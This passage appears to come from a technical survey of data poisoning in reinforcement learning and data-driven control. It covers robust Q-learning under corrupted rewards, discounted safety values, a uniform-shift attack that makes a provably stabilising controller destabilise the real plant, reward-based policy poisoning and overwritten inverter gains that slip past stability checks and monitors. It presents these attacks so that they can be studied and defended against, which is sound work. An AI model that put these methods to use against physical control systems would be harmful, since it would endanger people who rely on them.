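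Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards to leave a wide gap between good and bad actions. This helps only if the adversary's limit doesn't grow with the rewards. Machines that make many decisions a second also have a lower safe threshold, because they need a discount close to 1 to look far ahead. The braking car makes 20 decisions a second, so a discount of 0.9 mainly covers the next half-second. Looking about five seconds ahead requires 0.99, which reduces the safe threshold from 5% of the gap to 0.5%.

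Some tasks resist poisoning because of their structure. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. They ask whether an adversary can impose a policy while the total change it makes to rewards grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. The adversary must leave the target policy's rewards unchanged, or it would have to alter rewards in every episode. They give an optimisation problem that finds the largest margin by which the target policy can then outperform every alternative. The adversary can impose the policy within this limit on reward changes if and only if the margin is positive.

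For example, suppose a task has one state, and each action's reward is its feature multiplied by an unknown number. The target action has a feature of 0.5 and earns 0.3, while the alternative has a feature of 1 and earns 0.6. Keeping the target's reward at 0.3 fixes the unknown number at 0.6, so the alternative still looks twice as good. If the rewards were stored in a plain table, the adversary could lower the alternative's reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that their test also distinguished easy from hard targets in standard simulated tasks, but the guarantee covers only the linear approximation of a task.

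### Learning when some rewards are arbitrary

The thresholds so far limit the size of each falsification, but *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) limits how often falsification happens. At each step, the learner receives a genuine reward with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a false one with probability $\varepsilon$, which must be below one half. The false reward can take any value, however large, and can depend on everything that has happened so far. Genuine rewards are noisy and may occasionally be very large, but their variance must be finite.

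Ordinary Q-learning has no protection against corrupted rewards. If 1% of rewards are too high by 1,000, the average reward rises by 10, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the Q-values can rise by 100.

Maity and Mitra's algorithm stores every reward it receives for each state and action. It uses half of them to set a lower and an upper cutoff, then averages the rewards in the other half that fall between the cutoffs. This trimmed mean replaces the latest reward in the Q-learning update. For $M$ rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of the trimmed mean is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\sigma(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\ell/M})$, where $\ell$ grows slowly with the confidence required.

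A trimmed mean can still be far off when there are few rewards, or in the rare cases when the probabilistic guarantee fails, so the algorithm also uses an adaptive threshold. Early in training, it replaces every estimate with zero. Later, it accepts an estimate only if its size is below the threshold, which tightens as data accumulate. A threshold that is too tight would reject good estimates, while one that is too loose could let a single extreme estimate spread through the Q-table. Maity and Mitra prove that, after the early period, the algorithm very probably rejects nothing. If the engineer doesn't know the typical size of the rewards, a threshold that grows with time works almost as well.

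After $T$ steps, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that fades quickly, the largest error in any Q-value is at most about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\lambda(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\sigma$ now limits both the average size and the noise of the rewards, and $\lambda$ is the probability of visiting the least-visited state and action. The first term shrinks with more data, as it does without an attack. The second remains, but does not depend on how large the false rewards are.

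No algorithm can avoid an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$. Maity and Mitra prove this with two tasks that give the learner the same data but have different Q-values. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%. In one task, the genuine reward is always 0, and the adversary replaces 1% of rewards with 10. In the other, the genuine reward is 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and the adversary's false rewards follow the same distribution. The learner receives a reward of 10 in 1% of cases in both tasks, but the true averages are 0 and 0.1. If these rewards continue at every step with a discount of 0.9, the Q-values differ by 1. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the tasks, which is the full distance to the other policy in the worked case.

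This disguise is impossible if genuine rewards contain no noise. With enough samples, more than half of the rewards for each state and action are exactly right, so their median is the true value. Taking the median could help when a simulator computes each reward exactly from the state and action.

The factor $1/\lambda$ makes the upper bound 1,000 times larger if the learner visits one state and action only once in 1,000 steps. The lower bound contains no such factor, so it was unclear whether rarely visited states are especially vulnerable. A follow-up paper by the same authors, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), removes the factor from the corruption term. Its algorithm collects a long batch of data before each update, which reduces the noise in every estimate. It also tolerates false records of the next state. At low rates of corruption,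 these do less damage than corrupted rewards, because the learner knows the range of possible Q-values and can cut off anything outside it. The resulting error in each estimate is proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

Both algorithms must be given an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the theory covers only tasks with finite sets of states and actions. The trimming in the batch version works only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 8%. Neither algorithm would stop Huang and Zhu's adversary, who changes every reward for a given action in the same way and so leaves no majority of genuine rewards.

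Like clipping, trimming can suppress rare but important data. Suppose an action causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts, and each crash gives a reward of −1,000. The crashes lower the action's average reward by 1, but a learner that discards the most extreme 1% of rewards ignores them. This error is within the guarantee, which allows an error of around 3, before constants, when $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the standard deviation is about 32, as it is here.

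### Safety values

Because an average can hide a rare disaster, some learners track safety separately. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, start from a margin $h(x)$, which is negative when a state breaks a safety limit. The safety value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state $x$ onwards, given the best control and the worst physical disturbance. If it is zero or more, the machine can avoid failure forever. It satisfies

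$$V(x) = \min\{h(x),\ \max_u \min_w V(x')\},$$

where $w$ is the disturbance and $x'$ the next state.

Unlike the Bellman operator, the operator on the right-hand side is not a contraction. Whenever the next state's value is below the current margin, the operator passes it on unchanged, so an error in it doesn't shrink. For a parked car that has a margin of 1 metre and will stay where it is, the equation becomes $V = \min\{1, V\}$, which holds for every $V$ up to 1. If a corrupted update sets the value to −5, falsely marking the state as dangerous, clean updates leave it there forever, just as an error persists along a flat direction of a loss. If the corrupted value is 5, which makes the state look safer than it is, the next clean update corrects it to 1.

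Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, found the same problem when states are classed only as safe or unsafe. One solution of their equation labels every state and action unsafe. They prove that, in a system without randomness, every other solution marks a region in which the machine can stay safe forever. In their experiments, adding examples known to be safe helped keep the learner away from the false solution. Those examples would then need protection from tampering.

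The usual remedy is a discount. Li and colleagues replace the operator with

$$(1-\gamma)h(x) + \gamma \min\{h(x),\ \max_u \min_w V(x')\}$$

and prove that it is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. For the parked car, with a discount of 0.9, each clean update now removes a tenth of the error, and 39 updates reduce it from 6 metres to below 0.1. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted operator of this kind.

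The discounted value can be wrong even without an attack. Suppose a machine has a margin of 1 until it fails, and then −1 forever. If failure is certain in $n$ steps, the true safety value is −1, but the discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma^n$. With a discount of 0.9, the discounted value is positive when failure is at least seven steps away, so the learner labels the state safe even though failure is certain. With a discount of 0.99, this happens only when failure is at least 69 steps away. Li and colleagues prove that the discounted value approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Castellano and colleagues object that an approximately safe region may not be safe at all.

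The effect of corruption on the discounted value depends on what the adversary can change. If it consistently falsifies the margins by at most $\Delta$, the safety values also move by at most $\Delta$, because the operator takes a minimum over time instead of summing errors. An engineer who knows $\Delta$ can require a learned value of at least $\Delta$ instead of zero, on top of any allowance for the discount. But if the adversary can shift the target of every update by up to $e$, for instance by falsifying the recorded next states, the error can reach $e/(1-\gamma)$. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lets the learner recognise certain failure up to 68 steps ahead instead of 6, but it also raises the possible amplification of $e$ from 10 times to 100.

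Two recent papers propose ways to keep the contraction without distorting the safety value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) builds the discount into the definition of the value, so the operator's only fixed point equals the quantity that a standard control-theory method computes. *Contract2Reach* (2026) gets the contraction from how it divides the problem into discrete steps, and its solution converges to the original, undiscounted value.

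Jumps can also arise when a system learns a task and its safety value together. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, show that the discounted safety operator is a contraction for any fixed policy. But when the policy comes from Q-values that are still changing, a small change in them can completely switch the policy and therefore change the safety values. The contraction proof therefore doesn't cover the combined system. They prove that this system converges by having the safety values learn much faster than the task values, so that the safety estimates can keep up with the policy. An adversary who falsifies only the task reward could still affect the safety values, because switching the policy changes which behaviour they describe.

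## What happens when a controller is designed from poisoned data?

An engineer can compute a controller from the commands and states recorded in a single experiment, instead of training one by trial and error. If an adversary alters the record first, the engineer can follow a correct method and still produce a controller that makes the plant unstable.

### Two routes from a record to a controller

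A linear plant follows $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, where $A$ describes how the state evolves on its own and $B$ describes the effect of the commands. The engineer knows neither matrix and wants a gain $K$ for the feedback law $u_k = -Kx_k$. The closed loop then has the matrix $A - BK$, whose spectral radius must be below 1 for the system to be stable.

On the indirect route, the engineer fits $A$ and $B$ to the record, usually by least squares, and designs $K$ for the fitted model. The direct route has no separate modelling step. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) uses the fact that a weighted sum of a linear plant's recorded steps is another step the plant could make. The engineer searches for weighted sums that describe a stable loop, and these also determine $K$.

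For example, the plant $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$ is unstable without control, because deviations grow by 20% each step. If it starts at 1 and receives the commands 0, −1 and 0, its states are 1, 1.2, 0.44 and 0.528. On the indirect route, the engineer gets the coefficient 1.2 from the first step and learns from the second that each unit of command moves the state by one unit. To shrink each deviation to 0.3 of its size every step, the engineer picks $K = 0.9$. On the direct route, the engineer multiplies the second step by 0.9 and subtracts 0.08 times the first. The combined step goes from 1 to 0.3 with a command of −0.9, which gives the same controller.

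Both routes can come with a proof of stability. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), engineers can also make either design robust to noise or estimation errors if they have a bound on their size. Which route is better depends on the problem. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (2026) compares their computing time and data needs on plants that switch between several linear behaviours.

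### Persistent excitation

A record does little to identify a plant if the commands hardly vary or simply follow the state. Suppose the engineer had recorded the example plant while the feedback law $u_k = -0.5x_k$ was running. Every step would multiply the state by 0.7. A state coefficient of 1.2 with a command effect of 1 would fit this record, but so would a coefficient of 1.7 with an effect of 2, or a coefficient of 0.7 with no effect at all.

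Persistent excitation rules out this ambiguity. A sequence of $T$ commands is persistently exciting of order $L$ if the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_0 & u_1 & \cdots & u_{T-L} \\ u_1 & u_2 & \cdots & u_{T-L+1} \\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots \\ u_{L-1} & u_L & \cdots & u_{T-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The commands 0, −1 and 0 are persistently exciting of order 2, because the rows are (0, −1) and (−1, 0). A constant command is not, because its rows are identical.

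For a plant with $n$ state variables and $m$ commands, the engineer needs order $n+1$, which takes at least $(m+1)(n+1)-1$ steps. Willems and colleagues proved in 2005 that, if the plant is controllable (suitable commands can steer it to any state), the recorded states and commands then form a matrix of rank $n+m$. Without noise, only one pair $(A, B)$ fits such a record.

Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, proved that a record can be rich enough to stabilise a plant without being rich enough to identify it. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) gives an example with two state variables, one command input and two recorded steps. Many plants fit that record, but both recorded commands happen to match one feedback law. The recorded motion under that law has a spectral radius of about 0.87, so the law stabilises every plant that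 fits. By contrast, van Waarde and colleagues found that designing the best controller under a quadratic penalty requires essentially the same richness as identification.

### A shift that defeats every stabilising gain

Digge and colleagues assume that the engineer's commands are persistently exciting of order $n+1$. Their adversary knows neither the plant nor the design method, and assumes only that the engineer will choose a gain that stabilises whatever plant the recorded data describe.

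The attack makes the record fit a plant with the matrix $A + \delta I$ instead of $A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the number $\delta$ is the size of the shift. In the simplest version, the adversary adds $\delta$ times the current state to each recorded next state. The adversary doesn't need to know $A$, because the recorded next state already includes the effect of $A$.

Whatever gain the engineer picks, the loop that the engineer expects has the matrix $A + \delta I - BK$, which is the real loop's matrix plus $\delta I$. Adding $\delta I$ to a matrix adds $\delta$ to every eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the real loop, the corresponding eigenvalue of the expected loop is therefore $\tilde{\lambda} = \lambda + \delta$. The engineer has ensured that $|\tilde{\lambda}| < 1$, so

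$$|\lambda| = |\tilde{\lambda} - \delta| \ge |\delta| - |\tilde{\lambda}| > |\delta| - 1.$$

If $|\delta|$ is at least 2, every gain that stabilises the false plant gives every eigenvalue of the real loop an absolute value above 1, so the real loop is unstable.

In the example plant, a shift of 2 makes the coefficient look like 3.2. An engineer who wants a factor of 0.3 picks $K = 2.9$, but the real loop has a factor of $1.2 - 2.9 = -1.7$. A deviation changes sign and grows by 70% at each step, reaching about 200 times its initial size after ten steps.

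Digge and colleagues prove that a uniform shift smaller than 2 cannot defeat every design. With a shift of 1, the example plant's coefficient looks like 2.2. Any gain between 1.2 and 3.2 stabilises the false plant, and any between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises the real one, so an engineer who picks 1.9 is safe by luck. The minimum of 2 applies only when the adversary doesn't know the design. If the adversary knew that the engineer would aim for a closed-loop coefficient of 0.3, a shift just beyond −0.7 would be enough. The plant would already look stable, with a coefficient just under 0.5, and the engineer would choose a gain just too weak to stabilise the real one. Digge and colleagues also suggest that an adversary could make smaller changes by shifting only the directions closest to instability.

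The simplest version of the attack has a flaw. The first recorded step would end at 3.2, but the second would still start at 1.2. This matters little if the record is a collection of separate steps, but it would stand out in one continuous run. Digge and colleagues therefore give a second version, which builds an entire false run of the shifted plant from the recorded data. For the example plant, the runs would be:

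| Step | Command | Real state | False state, shift 2 | False state, shift −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.44 | 9.24 | −0.36 |
| 3 | – | 0.528 | 29.57 | 0.288 |

The shift of −2 is just as harmful as the shift of 2, but it doesn't produce the same suspiciously large numbers. It makes the coefficient look like −0.8, so an engineer aiming for a factor of 0.3 picks $K = -1.1$, and the real loop has a factor of 2.3.

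### Simulations with and without noise

Digge and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated chemical reactor that De Persis and Tesi had used to demonstrate their direct method. The reactor has four state variables and two inputs, and it is unstable without control. The simulated engineer applied 15 random commands to each input, one more than the minimum for persistent excitation, and used the direct method to compute a gain.

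With a shift of −2 and no noise, the software found a solution and reported no problem in either version. The expected loop settled, but the real one diverged exponentially, with all four eigenvalues outside the unit circle. When random noise of up to 0.05 affected the data, the attack again pushed all four eigenvalues outside the circle. Digge and colleagues then varied the noise and measured how large a shift was needed to move every eigenvalue outside it. This is a stricter test than instability, which needs only one eigenvalue outside. The proof covers only noise-free data, so the evidence for noisy data comes from this one reactor.

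The false run was much more conspicuous than the unchanged software output suggests. The reactor's eigenvalues lie between about 0.42 and 1.22, so a shift of −2 moves the smallest to about −1.58. Over 15 steps, deviations in the false record can grow roughly a thousandfold, compared with about twentyfold in the real reactor.

### A correct guarantee for the wrong plant

The usual checks in data-driven design do not detect this attack. The shifted plant is still controllable and the commands are unchanged, so the poisoned record passes the rank test. Without noise, a linear model also fits the record perfectly. The design method is proven to stabilise the plant that the record describes, but that plant differs from the real one, so the guarantee does not cover the real plant. The direct and indirect routes fail in the same way because both use the same record.

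An attacker could instead target the richness of the data. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Informativity for Observability* (2026) describes small changes that make a record fail a rank test and computes the smallest such change. The engineer then gets no certificate, which may cause delay but doesn't put a destabilising controller on the plant.

Richer data may even help an adversary. In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) studied an adversary who knows the design method but not the plant, and can make limited changes to both the commands and the measurements. In their simulations, very small changes could make the closed loop unstable, and stronger excitation sometimes made the attack more effective. Finding the most damaging change is a hard optimisation problem, and their algorithm finds only a local optimum, so the worst attack could do more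 damage than they measured.

Designing for a range of plants gives partial protection. *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (2025) gives conditions under which one controller works for every plant that fits the data, given a bound on the error in the data. In the example plant, a fixed gain can stabilise only a range of coefficients less than 2 wide, so an engineer who doesn't know the direction of the shift can allow for an error of just under 1 either way. Allowing for that much error requires a gain almost equal to the apparent coefficient, which leaves little freedom to tune the controller for anything else.

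### Policy poisoning

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) started this line of research. It studies an adversary who changes only the recorded rewards, by as little as possible, to make the learner adopt a particular policy. The adversary knows the original data and how the learner uses that data to estimate the plant and the rewards.

One of their learners designs a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimises a sum of penalties on the squared state and the squared command. The learner fits $A$ and $B$ to the recorded states, fits the penalties to the recorded rewards, and computes the best gain by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. False rewards leave the estimates of $A$ and $B$ correct but change the penalties, so the learner computes a gain that is optimal for the wrong penalties.

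Ma and colleagues prove that when a task has a finite table of states and actions, an adversary can impose any policy by falsifying the rewards. In the linear-quadratic case, the adversary can impose a policy only if it is the best policy for some permissible set of penalties. To guarantee this, their adversary chooses a false goal, solves the Riccati equation to find the best policy for it, and uses that policy as the target.

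The example plant shows how strict this condition can be. Suppose the learner knows the true coefficient of 1.2, uses a discount factor of 0.9 and always puts some penalty on the state. Solving the Riccati equation then gives a gain between about 0.27 and 1.2 for any such penalties, so false rewards cannot produce the gain of 2.9 from the shift attack. The loop's factor lies between 0 and about 0.93, which means false rewards can make the loop slow or wasteful but not unstable.

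Ma and colleagues tested their attack on a simulated vehicle that should drive to the origin. The learner had 400 recorded steps, and the adversary wanted the vehicle to stop near (0, 1) instead. The attack succeeded with a vector of reward changes of length 0.73, less than 1% of the original reward vector's length of 112.94. The feedback gains stayed almost the same as without the attack, so the vehicle was as stable as before. The main difference was a constant extra force of 1.35 towards the false destination.

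The cost of 0.73 may not be the minimum, because Ma and colleagues solved a stricter version of the problem that was easier to compute. Their general bounds on the cost cover only the finite-table case and grow in proportion to how much worse the target policy is than the best one.

King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, attacked the recorded states instead of the rewards. Their adversary finds the matrix closest to the real $A$ that would lead the learner to the chosen gain, then replaces the recorded data with data from a run of this false plant. In a simulated example with four state variables, every learned gain came within about 2% of its target. The attack resembles that of Digge and colleagues, but it requires full knowledge of the learner's method. Digge and colleagues' adversary doesn't need that knowledge, but it can't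 control which gain the engineer chooses and must change the data more.

### How far the assumptions hold

The eigenvalue proof covers linear plants with a fixed linear gain. Many nonlinear machines behave almost linearly near their operating point, so the same attack could make that point unstable. The proof does not show what happens further away, where actuator limits or the machine's nonlinearity may stop the deviation from growing or make it worse. It also does not cover a controller that keeps learning from clean measurements, and such a controller might correct the error.

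Digge and colleagues also assume that sensors measure every state variable. In many plants, some variables have no sensor, and the engineer must estimate them from the measured ones. The attack uses the complete state to construct its false run, so it would need changes to work from partial measurements.

Write access to the stored record is a stronger requirement. The adversary must change every state variable, so protecting even part of the record would block the uniform shift. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) assume such partial protection in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*. They prove that the data alone cannot always reveal poisoning, and they propose Secure DeePC, a controller that begins with only the protected records.

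Secure storage would not help if someone changed the plant's behaviour during the experiment. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose such a change as a defence against an intruder who is trying to learn the most damaging attack on a system. While the intruder collects data, the defender adds a hidden feedback command, so the intruder accurately measures a temporarily altered system. The effect does not depend on which learning algorithm the intruder uses. In simulations of an aircraft, the intruder learned less damaging attacks.

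Fotiadis and colleagues note that an adversary could use the same method to mislead an engineer. In the example plant, adding a hidden command of twice the state during the experiment would actually change the coefficient to 3.2. This adversary needs access to the actuators and can change the plant only in ways they allow. The reactor has two commands and four state variables, so hidden commands could not shift all four eigenvalues' directions by the same amount, as the uniform attack requires.

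The attack also depends on nobody checking the model independently. Digge and colleagues point out that fitting a model gives engineers a chance to look for inconsistencies, which they lose if they go straight from data to a controller. They could still fit a model to the same record as a check. A machine sampled 20 times a second usually changes little between samples, so its eigenvalues are close to 1. A shift of 2 would make a typical deviation appear to triple in a twentieth of a second, and a shift of −2 would make it appear to change sign. Either would look wrong to someone who knew the machine. Measuring one new step with a trusted sensor could also expose the attack on the example plant. With no command, the poisoned model predicts that a state of 1 will move to 3.2, but it would actually move to 1.2.

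Checking the plant model would not catch Ma and colleagues' attack, because the learner's estimates of $A$ and $B$ are correct. The engineer would have to compare the learned penalties with the intended ones, or avoid the attack by setting the penalties by hand instead of learning them from recorded rewards.

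## How does a wrong parameter become a dangerous physical state?

Poisoned design data can make a controller wrong from the start. Parameters can also go wrong while a machine is running, if a component keeps learning or receives new settings. In both cases, the feedback loop determines how the error affects the plant. Some loops limit a constant error to a small shift, while others let a brief disturbance grow very large before it dies away.

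### How far a constant error moves the plant

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, analyses a neural network that helps to control a plant. The network's parameters $\theta$ affect the next state in two ways. They influence the current command, $u_k = \pi(x_k, \theta)$, and they have already influenced the current state, from which the next one follows. The sensitivity $S_k = \partial x_k/\partial\theta$ measures how much the state changes per unit change in the parameters. The chain rule gives

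$$S_{k+1} = \Phi S_k + \Lambda, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $\Phi$ describes how the closed loop carries a deviation from one step to the next, and $\Lambda$ is the direct effect of the parameters on the next state. If both stay roughly constant and the spectral radius of $\Phi$ is below 1, the sensitivity settles at $(I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda$. A small parameter error $\tilde\theta$ then shifts the state by about

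$$\Delta x \approx (I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\,\tilde\theta.$$

For example, in a plant with one state variable, a parameter effect of 0.1 and a parameter error of 0.2, the error pushes the state by 0.02 at every step. If the loop coefficient $\Phi$ is 0.9, the shift grows from 0.02 to 0.038, then 0.054, and approaches 0.2. If the coefficient is 0.5, the shift approaches only 0.04. Both loops are stable, but the same error eventually shifts the state five times as far in the first. This recursion has the same form as the one for corrupted gradients, with $1-\Phi$ in place of $am$.

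The spectral radius alone does not determine the shift. A coefficient of −0.9 has the same spectral radius as 0.9, but the shift is only about 0.01 because successive pushes mostly cancel. The cost of a shift also depends on where the plant operates. Lippi points out that costs are nearly flat around the best operating point, so the extra cost there grows with the square of the shift, and a shift five times as large costs about 25 times as much.

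The size of a parameter error also does not reliably predict the harm it causes. A neural network usually has far more parameters than the plant has commands, so in any given state most directions of parameter error barely change the command. A small error in a direction that does change the command can therefore move the plant more than a large error in one that barely does.

### How the shifted state changes the data

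Once the plant moves, it produces different data. If the network keeps learning, its error affects what it learns next, and the parameters that suited the original data may no longer be the best.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) developed a general theory of models that change the data on which engineers later retrain them. It centers on stable points, which are parameters that stay the same after retraining on the data they produce. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard proofs that retraining converges require that the data change little when the parameters change, relative to the curvature of the loss.

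When a deployed model affects the data used to retrain it, retraining can shrink or amplify a parameter error. Suppose a model has one parameter, its loss has curvature $m$, and each unit of error in the deployed parameter shifts the next dataset enough to change the gradient by $s$. Retraining then turns an error $e$ into $(s/m)e$. With $m = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, an error of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 and then 0.05. With $s = 1.2$, the same error grows to 0.24 and then 0.288, even if the adversary has stopped.

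The return path also increases the error from a sustained attack. If the adversary adds a constant $D$ to the gradient in every round of retraining, the error approaches $D/(m-s)$ instead of $D/m$. With $D = 0.6$, $m = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, the limit doubles from 0.6 to 1.2.

*Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) applies the idea to plants whose behaviour reacts to the controller. For example, pedestrians may behave differently around a self-driving car. If the plant is strongly stable, a stable point exists as long as the sum of these reactions over a run is small enough. Early reactions matter more because they affect every later state. If the plant is unstable, the condition is much stricter for early reactions, though a stable point may exist even when the condition is not met.

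Good control can make errors harder to correct. A controller that holds the plant near its target produces data with little variation, so the learner gets little information about how the plant behaves elsewhere. Lippi calls this the identifiability trap. Low variation creates the same flat directions in the loss along which corrupted parameters persist.

A controller can also have a small error on its training data but a large error in operation. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study controllers that learn by copying an expert's recorded commands. They prove that, in some tasks, the errors of any smooth, deterministic copy grow exponentially with the length of the run, even though the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

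In one construction, the learner trains on recordings that could have come from either of two plants. Each plant has its own expert, whose commands would destabilise the other plant, so a learner that copies the recordings closely risks destabilising the real one. In a simulation of such a task, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned controllers. Recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states avoid the problem. The tasks are worst cases and involve no adversary, but they show that a low training error does not guarantee a small physical deviation.

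### Why the learner must move more slowly than the plant

After each parameter update, the plant needs time to settle. Until then, its measurements partly reflect the old parameters, so a fast learner keeps correcting an error it has already corrected. Engineers therefore usually make the learner much slower than the plant, an approach called time-scale separation.

According to Lippi, if the plant has settled before each update, gradient descent reduces the loss at every step when the learning rate is below $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature of the loss. With $L = 1$, a learning rate of 1.5 shrinks the error by multiplying it by −0.5 at each update, but a rate of 2.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so the error grows.

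The $2/L$ condition is not enough if the plant is still moving when the learner updates. Suppose a learner adjusts a setpoint $u$, and the plant's state $z$ moves a fifth of the way towards $u$ at each step. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}z^2$, and the learner uses the measured state as its gradient, so $u$ becomes $u - az$. A step size of $a = 1.5$ satisfies the $2/L$ condition, but the loop oscillates and its deviations grow by about 5% per step. The loop is stable only if $a$ is below 1.

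Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, give an explicit limit for this kind of loop. They start with a learning step that would converge if the plant settled instantly, and multiply it by a factor $\delta$. The real loop converges if $\delta$ is below both 1 and

$$\bar\delta = \frac{c_S(1-c_F)}{L_{\text{fix}}\,L_S\,(c_S+L_R)}.$$

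The constant $c_F$ is the share of a plant deviation that remains after one step, and $c_S$ is the share of the learner's error that one full step would remove if the plant had settled. $L_{\text{fix}}$ measures how far the plant's resting point moves when the parameter changes. $L_S$ and $L_R$ measure how strongly the update reacts to plant deviations and to the parameter.

For the setpoint example with a full step of 1, $c_F$ is 0.8 and all the other constants are 1, so the guaranteed limit is 0.1, ten times stricter than the true limit of 1. The guaranteed limit becomes even stricter as the plant slows down. If the plant moved only a tenth of the way at each step, the guaranteed limit would halve to 0.05.

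In simulations with three state variables, Carnevale and colleagues chose a learning step that converged when the plant was assumed to settle instantly. The same step made the loop unstable when the plant's dynamics were included, but it worked once they reduced it to their limit. *Online Feedback Optimization for Monotone Systems without Timescale Separation* (2025) proves that learning can converge at any speed for a class of plants in which a higher input never leads to a lower state.

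Faster learning also leaves less room for delay and controller switching if the loop is to stay stable. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) gives a stability condition for AI agents that adapt and switch controllers during operation. It takes the rate at which deviations decay when the parameters stay fixed, then subtracts a term each for adaptation, delay and switching. The loop is stable if the result is positive.

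In one simulation, the decay rate was 0.609 per second and the three terms subtracted from it were 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197. This left a margin of 0.217, and the loop settled. With much faster adaptation and switching and a longer delay, the margin fell to −4.662 and the loop diverged. A negative margin does not prove instability, because a positive margin is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Some of the constants are also estimates, which Eslami and Yu derived from the loop's eigenvalues.

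### Frozen and adapting networks on an oscillator

Lippi tested how learning speed affects a simulated oscillator, a simple model of a joint in a wearable robot. The oscillator is unstable without control, and its behaviour includes a cubic term that matters only in large movements. A conventional controller ran throughout, and a neural network added a correction.

The network first trained on 150 samples of a small movement with an amplitude of 0.3 radians, where the cubic term was almost invisible. Lippi then froze the network and asked the system to follow a much larger movement. In 64 of 100 runs, it diverged. The average errors over the other 36 runs were:

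| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With network learning online, clipped gradients | 0.0044 |
| With network learning too slowly | 0.710 |
| With network learning too fast, no clipping | 19.3 |

The frozen network looks better than the conventional controller only because the table leaves out the runs that diverged. The slow learner's results varied so widely that a few bad runs probably dominate its average. The fast learner had a higher learning rate and no clipping, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the failure.

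The experiment involved no attack. Clean but narrow data were enough to make the frozen network dangerous. A version trained with a method that removes bias from the calibration data still had an error of 0.212 when frozen and distorted the movement's amplitude by 48%. A classical adaptive controller, which has a simpler structure and keeps adjusting, had an error of 0.0062, close to that of the online network.

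The divergence also shows that the sensitivity formula, which predicts a bounded shift, applies only near the state at which engineers calculate $\Phi$ and $\Lambda$. With the larger movement, the shift took the oscillator into a region where the cubic term dominated and the linear approximation failed.

### Corrupted gains

Under the law $u = -Kx$, an error in the feedback gain $K$ alters the command in proportion to $x$ rather than by a constant amount, so it has no effect while the plant rests at zero. The error changes $\Phi$, and with it the plant's response to the next disturbance.

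*Exposing the Invisible* (Alexakis, Drewniak and Konstantinou, 2026) describes such an attack on the inverters that connect renewable generators to a power grid. Each inverter tracks the grid's phase and frequency with a feedback loop called a phase-locked loop, which has one gain for the current error and another for the accumulated error. An adversary with access to the supervisory system overwrites these gains once. As long as the gain for the accumulated error stays above zero, the loop keeps the same resting point, so an operator who compares the readings with their usual values sees nothing wrong.

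The effect appears after a disturbance, such as a sudden change in load. In simulations of a weak grid, the inverter's frequency estimator could destabilize the system if it was too slow or too fast. In a network with mainly resistive lines, recovery from a voltage sag took from 0.1 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the speed of the estimator and the settings of the power controller.

In *Stable but Unsafe*, Eslami and Yu analyse the same weakness in a system where an AI agent regularly sends new gains to a controller. Before a gain takes effect, the agent and the controller check that the loop matrix $A - BK$ has a spectral radius below 1. The adversary therefore uses only gains that pass this check.

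A standard monitor for sensor attacks does not detect these gains. It runs a model of the plant, predicts each measurement and corrects its estimate using the difference:

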